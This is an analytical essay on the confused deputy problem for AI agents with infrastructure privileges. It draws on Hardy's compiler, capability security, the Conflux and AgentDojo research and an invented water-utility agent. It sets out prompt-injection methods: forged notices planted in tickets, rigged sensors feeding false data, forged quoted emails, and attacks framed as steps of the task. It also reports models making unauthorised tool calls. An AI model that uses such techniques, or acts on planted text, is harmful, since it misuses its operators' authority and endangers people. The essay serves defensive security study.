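# The confused deputy problem for obedient AI agents with infrastructure privileges

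## The confused deputy: a privileged program that misuses its authority for someone else

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. It is a deputy because it acts at another party's request, and confused because it doesn't keep track of whose permission each action should depend on. An attacker can exploit it with an ordinary request, made in the right way, without breaking into the program or altering its code.

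The problem is decades older than modern AI, but it bears directly on AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, typically gives it a login to servers, accounts or machinery. The agent then reads requests, emails, tickets and logs written by many people, any of whom may influence how it uses the login. This can happen even when the agent has no hostile aims and is trying to follow what it takes to be its instructions.

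### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a three-page article by Norm Hardy, a senior architect at Key Logic. In it, Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and optionally name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in the directory where it was stored.

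SYSX also held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing records. One user learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

Hardy looked for the faulty line of code and found none. The compiler code that sent debugging output wherever the user asked was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when somebody granted the compiler the licence for a different purpose. To notice this, the person granting the licence would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it was not clear what to do.

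Hardy considered having the compiler check file names and rejected every version of this obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Every version requires the compiler to guess from a file's name whether the user may write to it, and the name does not contain that information.

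According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it could not indicate which authority a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority alone. An attempt to open the billing file that way would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and permissions governed more than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for when a program may open a file, it took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

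### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the condition that let this happen ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is entitled to enter. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request. A program that cannot specify which permission it is using also cannot restrict that permission to a particular purpose.

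Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which in computer security is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file when installing it. A customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to one of his own files instead of typing a file name. The compiler would use the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging text. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability to it, so the compiler wouldn't need to check file names. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the Unix file descriptor, a handle to an open file, as an everyday approximation. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the handle.

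Both the slides and Miller and colleagues simplify Hardy's story by giving the compiler write access to the billing file itself, because it records charges there. Miller and colleagues correctly note that the point about confused deputies is the same, but the two versions need different remedies. In the original, a licence that covered only the statistics file would have protected the billing records. It would not have protected the statistics, since a user could still name that file, and Hardy reminds his readers to protect it too. In the simplified version, the compiler needs the permission that the attacker exploits, so removing the permissions it doesn't need would not stop the attack. An agent whose job is to change servers or machinery usually also needs the permissions an attacker would exploit.

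Even with capabilities, Miller and colleagues warn, a program that holds several keys and tries each in turn until one works can still become a confused deputy. In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Given a set of memory locations that an attacker would like to change, the program is safe if, for every location in the set, either the final value is the same whatever code the attacker runs, or the attacker could have written that final value there himself. In a confused deputy attack, therefore, the attacker uses the deputy to control a value that he has no right to write.

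Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities stop the compiler attack, where the attacker supplies the target. They also gave very small programs in which capabilities do not help. In one, the deputy copies the contents of a location that the attacker can write to into a protected location. They liken this to an SQL injection attack, where text from a web visitor ends up corrupting a database. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to the protected location, depending on a true-or-false flag that the attacker can set. In both programs, the deputy already holds the right to the protected location and writes to the intended target, and the attacker influences only the value written. Some restrictions would let capabilities stop every attack, but Rajani and colleagues say that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

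Some outside influence is proper. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler, the charge depends on the source file, so a customer can legitimately change the billing records by submitting a longer program. They handle this with endorsement, in which the programmer marks a piece of code as deliberately acting on outside input, and the test for attacks excludes that code.

### Agents, tool calls and planted text

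A language model by itself only produces text. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe an agent as a model working in a loop, which observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do next and acts. They write the step as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, \mathbf{M}_t)$$

The model $f$ produces the next action $a_t$ from the user's request $p$, the record $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ of all earlier actions and their results, and a memory $\mathbf{M}_t$ that persists between tasks.

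Most of an agent's actions are tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how these work. The surrounding software shows the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model produces a structured request with specific values, such as the name of a database query and the customer number to look up. The software executes the request and returns the result, which becomes part of what the model reads at the next step. So ordinary software, not the model, accesses the database, using credentials the operator provided and acting on text the model produced. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a popular connection standard, between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools act on things instead of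 just reading them.

The formula puts the user's request, a web page the agent fetched and a database reply into the same input. In security engineering, a principal is a party whose authority an action draws on. For agents, it is useful to extend the term to anyone whose text influences the action, which means an agent can have a great many principals. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and that strangers can leave text for the agent there.

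Indirect prompt injection exploits the confused deputy problem. An attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, in order to change what the agent does. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent as a user. Siu and colleagues point out that an instruction in a document isn't proof of an attack, since a recipe is full of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. They count an event as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. An email that gets a summarising agent to send customer records to an outside address meets both conditions.

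The difficult cases are actions that do fit the task. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. Paying is part of the task, but they class this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. Their overall formula for a secure action does not rule it out. It requires that the action serve the task, and also that either each instruction come from an authenticated source or the action serve the task. Any action that meets the first requirement therefore meets the second, so the condition on sources has no effect. Their judgment about the payment example seems right and the formula seems too weak, which suggests that the definitions are still unsettled.

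### Two problems under one name

Researchers apply "confused deputy" to agents in two different ways, and the remedies differ.

In the overreaching-user case, a genuine, logged-in user asks the agent for something that only the agent may reach. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for this. They write $\mathbf{R}$ for the set of permitted pairs, so that $(a, b) \in \mathbf{R}$ means that $a$ may access $b$. The attack occurs when the agent's action reaches a target for which

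$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it performs administrative work there. The agent should have used the employee's permissions but used its own. Hardy's compiler is another example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission passes the job to another agent that has it.

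In the planted-text case, a legitimate user makes a legitimate request, and a third party's words steer the agent while it works. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses "confused deputy" only for this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *DelegateGuard* (2026) calls it the classic confused-deputy problem, which attackers now exploit through the material a user asks the agent to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests treating prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

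The condition from Siu and colleagues does not flag the planted-text case, because both the user and the agent are allowed to read the customer records. The email's author lacks permission, but the condition does not consider the author. Checking each action against the user's permissions works well against an overreaching user, but it can fail against planted text because the user is allowed to take the action. Catching planted text requires some way to establish whose words led to the action.

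*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) defines the confused deputy problem broadly enough to cover both cases. The problem occurs when a user lacks a privilege that a deputy holds, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. Gallo applies this definition to Hardy's compiler. It also fits the planted email, if the email counts as a request from its author.

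Read literally, though, the definition also fits proper behaviour. Hardy's customers had no right of their own to write to the statistics file, and the compiler wrote there because they ran it, which is what its licence was for. The condition from Siu and colleagues has the same problem. Deputies exist to do things for people that those people may not do themselves, so it is hard to distinguish the service from its abuse using only permissions and causes. Gallo allows for an answer by letting a person's privileges include operations the person may cause, as well as those he may perform. But somebody must then decide in advance that customers may cause statistics to go into that file, and must word the privilege so that it does not cover debugging text. Miller and colleagues explain that the compiler in their version had the right to write to the billing file but used that right for the wrong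 purpose.

### An invented example: the water utility's agent

In an invented example, a water utility runs an agent in its control room. The agent keeps the pressure in the mains within limits and works through maintenance tickets. Its most powerful tool changes pump set-points, the pressures that the pumps' controllers try to hold. The agent reads four kinds of input.

| Input | Who can write it | May the writer change set-points without the agent? |
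|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The utility's control engineers | Yes |
| Requests typed during a shift | Duty controllers and field technicians, all logged in | Controllers yes, technicians no |
| Maintenance tickets | Field technicians, outside contractors, and members of the public, whose leak reports a web form copies into tickets word for word | No |
| Pressure readings | The sensors, and in practice also the contractors who calibrate them and anyone who gains access to a sensor or its radio link | No |

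Pressure readings are a form of telemetry, the logs, metrics and sensor values that show a system's state. The agent's only tools let it read all tickets and readings, comment on tickets and close them, and set any of the utility's pumps to any value within that pump's rated range. It uses a single service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The account's authority is ambient because it works for every pump on every call, no matter whose words prompted the call. Some of the older pipes cannot withstand the pumps' full rated range.

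Suppose a field technician has just repaired a main and asks the agent to raise the pressure at the nearest pump so that he can test the joint. He is who he claims to be, but he isn't authorized to change set-points, and the agent is. If the agent complies, this is the overreaching-user case, even if his motives are good and the joint holds.

Now suppose a duty controller tells the agent to deal with the night's tickets. One of them came in through the public web form but reads like a note from the engineering department giving a new set-point for a pump. The controller and the agent are both allowed to change that pump, but the person who filled in the form is not. This is the planted-text case, and it is awkward in the same way as the recipe page and the payment method, because adjusting a pump in response to a ticket is sometimes the right thing to do, for example when the ticket is a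 genuine report of a burst main.

A contractor can tamper with a sensor so that it reports low pressure. The agent then raises the set-point, as the utility wants it to when pressure is low, and the contractor has changed the operation of a pump he has no right to control. The reading doesn't resemble an instruction, and the action serves the task as far as the agent can tell. This is still a confused deputy attack by Rajani and colleagues' definition, of the kind in which the attacker supplies a value and the deputy writes to the usual place.

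## Why an agent that faithfully follows instructions can be exploited

In the invented example, a stranger with access to a web form can influence the water utility's pumps, even though the agent has no hostile aims and nobody has altered its software. The argument below is that this comes from how such agents work, not from a defect in one of them.

1. An operator who deploys an agent hands over the interpretation of instructions, along with the privileges to act on them.
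2. Useful work often requires the agent to act on instructions and claims in documents that other people wrote.
3. The model receives the operator's words and everyone else's in one stream of text, and nothing enforces a boundary between them.
4. Obedience means carrying out the instructions that count. It doesn't settle whose instructions those are.

It follows that an agent can be fully obedient and still use its privileges for someone who lacks them.

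The duty controller who tells the agent to deal with the night's tickets doesn't list the steps, as he would for an ordinary script. The agent has to work out what each ticket requires and what to do about it. Hardy's compiler performed a fixed set of operations, so someone reading its code carefully could in principle have found every place where it wrote a file. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of how coding agents handle human approvals, describes the deputy in an agent as a model-controlled loop whose behaviour nobody can list exhaustively in advance. The agent's privileges determine how much a misreading matters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

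The second premise rules out the simplest defence, which is to tell the agent to ignore any instruction it finds in a document. Much of a control room's work is following such instructions. When an alarm goes off, staff open a runbook, a written procedure for that kind of fault, and do what it says. Tickets are requests by definition. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an agent takes instructions by design whenever it deals with a third party, consults its stored memory or loads a skill file. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act on the email depends on whether that approval is real. A defence that stops the agent from relying on outside text will also make it ignore genuine approvals.

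### One stream of text

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls the condition in the third premise context flattening. The software around the model combines fetched web pages, the user's request and the operator's standing instructions, and the model processes them as a single sequence. Developers try to distinguish the parts by wrapping each one in role tags that label it as the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own earlier reasoning or the output of a tool. They also train models to give some roles more authority than others.

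Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all the tags removed, the figure was 83%. With the whole conversation wrapped in the tag for user messages, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The model represented the text according to how it sounded, and the tag made almost no difference.

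A classifier of this kind shows what a model represents, which may differ from what the model acts on. Ye and colleagues therefore also planted forged reasoning that imitated a model's own style, then had another model reword it to remove that style while keeping the argument. The rewording cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style affects behaviour too. The evidence covers only the models they tested, and better training might yet teach a model to respect its tags.

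Lan and colleagues observe that a model that follows instructions perfectly would carry out planted instructions exactly as written. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, likewise describes prompt injection as turning an agent's ability to follow instructions against it. Adding the instruction "obey only the duty controller" helps only if the agent can tell which words are the controller's. Even then, the controller has told the agent to deal with the tickets, so obeying him means acting on what they say, and he never specified how far.

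### The contrast with SQL injection

The phrase "inherently confusable deputy" comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He thinks comparing the two attacks misleads security professionals, though he grants that they look alike. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. If a website carelessly pastes a visitor's text into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. Prompt injection also involves text supplied as data that the system treats as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him.

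Programmers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command. This works because a database engine handles commands and stored values differently. According to David C, a language model has no such distinction, and "there is only ever 'next token'", the next piece of text that the model predicts. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark the data for it, or scan for planted commands, but he describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't contain it.

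David C therefore prefers to treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, but he argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. A designer should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the agent has. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he concludes, it may not be a good use for a language model. A utility whose old pipes cannot withstand its pumps' full range would have to seriously consider that its system may not be a good use for one.

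He also passes on a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Under this rule, the utility's agent could not change any pump for the rest of a task once it had read one public leak report.

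David C writes that there's "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Without a built-in boundary between instructions and data, there is no guarantee that a model will resist an attack. That doesn't determine how often a well-trained model will fail, because the model might learn to tell the two apart. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, also treats the weakness as architectural. It finds from test results that defences reduce the risk only partly, and that the reductions are hard to compare because the studies use different agents, attacks and criteria for success.

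The comparison with SQL has another limit, which matters more for an agent that runs machinery. A parameterised query stops a visitor's text from acting as a command, but it doesn't stop the visitor from entering a false address, which the database will store. Even if somebody built the equivalent boundary for language models, an agent could still act on false data.

### Forged instructions and false facts

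An attacker can therefore exploit an obedient agent in two ways. He can forge an instruction that replaces the agent's goal with his own, or he can make a false claim so that a harmful action looks like the best way to achieve the goal the agent already has. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with a website that offers airline tickets for £100. One version of the page tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. Another promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The refund offer contains no instruction and may be honest, but if the owner is lying, the agent buys from him because it is looking for the cheapest ticket. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which trains agents against simulated attacks, also lists false claims and planted instructions as separate types of attack.

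An attacker could send a forged instruction to the utility's pumps through the public leak form. The attacker fills in the form with text that reads like a notice from the engineering department, saying that the target pressure for the hill district is now close to the top of the pump's range until further notice. The ticket system copies the text into a ticket. When the duty controller tells the agent to deal with the tickets, the agent reads this one, takes it for a change to its standing instructions and calls the tool that changes set-points. The call succeeds because the service account has permission for every pump, and the agent then works towards the attacker's target. An agent with a good grasp of the utility's purposes might well catch this, because the new target contradicts the standing limits and engineers don't announce changes through the leak form.

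The false-fact route is less conspicuous and involves no instructions. Several people, or one person several times, use the form to report that the taps in the hill district have run dry. The contractor from the earlier example, who calibrates the sensors, has made one of them read low. The agent's goal is still to keep the pressure within limits, and the reports and the reading both indicate that the pressure has fallen, so it raises the set-point within the pump's rated range. The pressure was actually normal, and the increase bursts an old main.

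A second model that checked the agent's work would probably approve this action. Siu and colleagues' test of whether an action serves the user's task depends on the action, the task, and the record of everything that has happened so far. The false reports are part of that record, so a checker that reads it will reach the same wrong conclusion as the agent, even if it reasons well. The test of sources that Siu and colleagues propose may not help either, because it is about who wrote the inputs that functioned as instructions, and a pressure reading functions as evidence.

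It helps to write down what a faithful agent does. Let $U(a, w)$ be the value to the operator of taking action $a$ when the world is in state $w$, and let $e$ be all the evidence the agent has. A perfectly faithful agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a, w) \mid e\,]$$

The attacker cannot change the operator's $U$ or access the tools, but he writes part of $e$. If he can make the evidence give the harmful action the highest expected value, an agent that follows the formula exactly will take that action every time, while an agent that ignores half of its low-pressure readings will take it half the time. So for a given set of beliefs, making the agent more faithful to the operator makes the attack more reliable.

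The qualification about beliefs is important because an agent could also become more sceptical. It could ask who could have written each report and give less weight to the ones that anybody could have faked. But scepticism is different from faithfulness, and if the agent discounts honest reports of dry taps, people go without water. As Schlichtkrull puts it, "Persuadability is a feature, not a bug." An agent that looks things up ought to change its plans in response to what it finds.

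The agent also cannot pick out the lies by their wording. Schlichtkrull cites evidence that human experts do no better than chance at detecting deception from surface form, and that models can imitate a truthful style. He suggests that agents work as human fact-checkers do, by choosing the claims worth checking, looking for independent evidence and investigating the source. He tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios, and without help every model passed most of the misleading documents on to its user. They passed on far fewer when they also had a fact-check and a warning about the source. The test asked only whether a document belonged in a summary, so it is weak evidence about agents that operate equipment, but independent checking seems to be the right kind of remedy. The utility's agent could compare the low reading with a flow meter at the next pumping station, which would work unless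 the attacker had also compromised the flow meter.

Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models may also be more vulnerable to forged instructions, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. They tested only one small model, and the evidence from larger ones is mixed at best. In Ye and colleagues' tests, all but one of the models ignored a plain planted command almost every time, and successful attacks needed a more convincing disguise. Training can evidently teach a model to distrust text that looks like a planted command, but a false pressure reading looks like any other pressure reading, so the model has no comparable cue to learn.

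### What the text cannot reveal and what permissions cannot choose

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the argument more exact with two propositions. It distinguishes two kinds of information that a defence might use. Model-level information is whatever the model contains or produces, such as its internal states, its classification of a passage as an instruction, or its decision to refuse. System-level information exists outside the model and includes who wrote each document and who holds which permissions.

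Their first proposition concerns defences that use only model-level information and the user's request. It states that, if we assume nothing about how well the model behaves, no deterministic defence of this kind can guarantee that it will never admit an unauthorised action. To prove it, they compare two situations in which the user makes the same request and the model receives exactly the same text. In one, the author of a document has the right to have the action carried out. In the other, an attacker without that right has written the same words. The text doesn't show who wrote it, so the defence receives identical information in both situations and must return the same verdict. If it allows the action, it allows an unauthorised one when the author is the attacker. If it refuses, it blocks a legitimate one when the author is genuine.

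The proposition is worded slightly too strongly. A defence that refuses everything uses only model-level information and never admits an unauthorised action, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt recognise a little later. The proof does show that a defence limited to the text cannot both stop the attacker and let the legitimate author through. This still matters for the utility, because if an engineer and a stranger can submit the same sentence, a defence cannot tell them apart by examining the sentence. The ticket system, however, records which tickets came through the public form. The utility has only to keep that record somewhere the ticket's author cannot write to, and use it.

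An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows the same point in practice. They generated pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. They then gave the emails, without the user's instructions, to two Meta classifiers that detect planted prompts. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They are designed to detect phrases that try to override a model's instructions, and these emails contained none, so the scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem. But a careful attacker would leave such phrases out too.

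Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's second proposition is that the opposite kind of defence, which uses only authorship and permissions, cannot identify the action the user wants. The proof again compares two situations with the same people, permissions and two authorised actions. In one situation only the first action completes the user's task, and in the other only the second does. The defence cannot tell the situations apart, so it must either refuse both actions or choose without knowing which is right. For example, the duty controller may set any pump to any value in its range. When he asks the agent to restore pressure on the hill, his permissions cover the right pump and a dozen wrong ones, and the agent can find the right one only by interpreting his request.

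A workable defence needs permissions to fix what the agent may do and the model to choose among the permitted actions. The *Conflux* design works this way, and allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. But Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that an attacker may use authority he already holds. If a duty controller lies to the agent, a permission check will not stop the agent from acting on the lie.

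### Would an agent that understood its operator be safe?

One might object that this applies only to agents that follow instructions literally. An agent aligned with the operator's intent would know the utility doesn't want burst mains, and would refuse to cause one no matter how cleverly someone asked.

An agent that knows its operator's purpose is better at resisting forged instructions that plainly conflict with that purpose, and clearer knowledge helps more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested three leading models on 300 scenarios in which a user delegated a task and a later message asked for something outside it. The models complied with the out-of-scope request less often when they had seen a history of legitimate requests. The rate fell from about 30% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by less for the other two models. In another test, when the user said explicitly that messages to outsiders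 needed his approval, two of the three models stopped sending unapproved ones altogether.

But the agent also needs to know what is true, and knowing what the operator wants doesn't tell it that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian formalize this in a proof. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same things, including the results of any checks it has made, in two states of the world. In one state the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has created the same appearances and the action is harmful. The agent's policy can depend only on what it observes, so it takes the action with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate action with probability $1 - p$. These error rates add up to 1 whatever the agent's values are, so a better understanding of the operator's wishes cannot reduce the total.

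One test shows how an attacker can exploit a model that seems to understand its user well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as an email assistant, received a message claiming that the user had authorised a reply, and correctly flagged it as a prompt injection. An attacking model then rewrote the email until it contained a forged earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. This time the assistant sent the reply, explaining that the user wanted it and had "explicitly stated" her authorisation.

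The proof assumes two states that the agent cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs always exist. The agent could distinguish some pairs by asking the user, others by verifying the sender's identity cryptographically or consulting an independent record. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents act with less supervision, but the proof doesn't establish this. So the objection is partly right, because an agent that understands its operator and has good ways of checking claims should be much safer than one that obeys literally. But the checks provide information that understanding alone cannot, and somebody has to build them.

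### People can be deceived too

Human staff can be deceived in the same way. A caller who pretends to be from engineering can talk a controller into changing a pump's settings, and a night shift would probably respond to a dozen false reports of dry taps much as the agent did. If a utility can trust people with its pumps, it isn't obvious why it should hesitate to trust an agent with them.

The comparison with people is fair as far as false facts go, but utilities don't have to rely on staff to see through every lie. A control room can require its staff to call engineering back on a known number, or to get a colleague's agreement, before a risky change. These rules work even when a caller is convincing, because they don't depend on the judgement of the person taking the call. The comparison suggests that an agent with the same powers needs similar rules.

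The agent is also worse off than a human controller in some ways. A controller who reads a note from the public form knows where he read it and is unlikely to mistake it for his own thoughts. The models that Ye and colleagues studied did something close to that when they accepted forged reasoning as their own. Attacks on agents are also easier to refine and reuse. In the email experiment, the attacking model could revise its message up to 15 times per run, and emails tuned against one assistant often worked unchanged on other companies' models. Fooling one night controller teaches an attacker much less about how to fool the controller at another utility.

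However, software can check every action an agent takes, which would exhaust a human supervisor. David C also points out that an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, so operators who log failed tool calls may notice it early.

### How well Hardy's concept fits

The last objection is to the name "confused deputy". Hardy's compiler served two sources of authority, its licence and its user, and couldn't indicate which one a given request relied on. Lan and colleagues argue that an agent's problem is different because "the ambiguity here concerns what the principal intended". *Approval Laundering* calls its use of the confused deputy a framing analogy and treats prompt injection as a related but distinct threat. As the previous section explained, Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases where users overreach.

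Lan and colleagues' distinction fits some cases better than others. Suppose the agent knows that a ticket came from the public and that it asks for a change to a pump. The controller told the agent to deal with the tickets, and it has to guess whether he meant to include requests like this one. Here the agent is uncertain about what its principal intended. With a forged instruction, though, the agent mistakes a stranger's words for an engineer's. This is quite close to Hardy's problem, in which the compiler couldn't keep two authorities apart. The email assistant made the same kind of mistake as the agent when it took a forged quotation for its user's own words.

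Attacks that feed an agent false facts fit the name "confused deputy" least well. An agent that responds to a rigged sensor knows whom it serves and what they want but is wrong about the pressure, so "deceived" would be a better word than "confused". It still counts as a confused deputy under the definition by Rajani and colleagues, which depends only on whether an attacker gets to control a value that he has no right to write. For an operator who wants to know what could go wrong, this is probably more useful than a definition based on the agent's state of mind.

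The most important practical difference is in the remedy. Hardy could propose a separate capability for each purpose because the compiler's programmer knew, when writing the code, which write was for statistics and which was for debugging. An agent decides what an action is for at run time, after reading the strangers' text. If the utility gave its agent a separate capability for every pump, the agent would still have to choose one based on the same tickets and readings, and a false report from the hill district would lead it to choose that district's pump.

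## Controlled tests of how often models obey planted instructions

To measure how often a model obeys planted instructions, researchers give an agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, plant an instruction in something the agent has to read, and check what it did. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. Studies differ on what counts as success, how the attacker words the instruction, and how many attempts the attacker gets. These choices can change the measured rate for a single model from almost 0% to almost 100%.

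### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that several later studies reuse. It simulates an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has invented data and tools for reading and changing it, with 74 tools across the four. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The planted text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it and where the agent will look during the user's task.

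Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 test cases, and the four environments together have 629. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated data for whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker. They did not use a second model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

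The benchmark scores usefulness and security separately, because an agent could get a perfect security score by doing nothing. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

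The 2024 results are dated, but they show what can affect a score. Even without an attack, no model solved more than 66% of the tasks. The best general-purpose attack told the agent it had to do something else before the user's task. When this message used the right names for the model and the user, it succeeded against GPT-4o, then a leading model, in 47.7% of cases. A wrong name cut the rate by about half. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the tools return, the rate was 92%.

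Less capable models had lower attack success rates, probably because they often accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. A low score can therefore reflect incompetence. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo accounts for this by also running each injection task on its own, as if the user had asked for it. The paper puts the benchmark's current size at over 900 combinations.

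All of AgentDojo's injection tasks instruct the agent to do something, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the water utility's agent would resist false readings from a rigged sensor.

### Cheaper models, flagships and the wording of the request

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026), mainly an audit of agent software by an independent security researcher, summarises the broadest recent comparison, a test of 27 models. A trial counts as a success for the attacker if the model issues an unauthorized tool call or reproduces a secret marker that the test uses as evidence. The test software blocks any real consequences, so the attacker's success rate measures attempts.

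The 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagships at 0.189. Rates varied widely within both groups. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, and some flagships had high rates. The paper gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, but a threefold difference across 27 models is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is also the opposite of the 2024 pattern, in which more capable models were easier to attack, and is evidence against Lan and colleagues' concern that more capable models might be more vulnerable.

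Mellafe Zuvic infers from prices that operators have good reason to choose a cheap model for an agent that reads tickets all night, but doesn't claim to know which models any company runs.

In a separate experiment, Mellafe Zuvic gave models the same dangerous request, phrased either as a crude command or as a step needed to finish the user's task.

| Model | Attempt rate, crude command | Attempt rate, framed as part of the task |
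|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

Gemma would have appeared immune if the test had used only crude commands. The framing probably works because an agent has to learn some of the steps of its job from what it reads. Latam-GPT is the exception. Its rate rose in English, but the rise was not statistically significant after adjustment, and its rate fell in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that the model may resist attacks better in Spanish, or may have had trouble producing tool calls in the test's format.

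These figures call for some caution because one author wrote the attacks and ran the tests, the planted text always arrived by the same route, and each scenario lasted a single turn. The full tables for the 27 models are in a companion manuscript by the same author. An attempt also doesn't always lead to a breach, because the software around an agent may refuse the call. But the utility's agent has a service account that works on every pump, so nothing would block its attempt.

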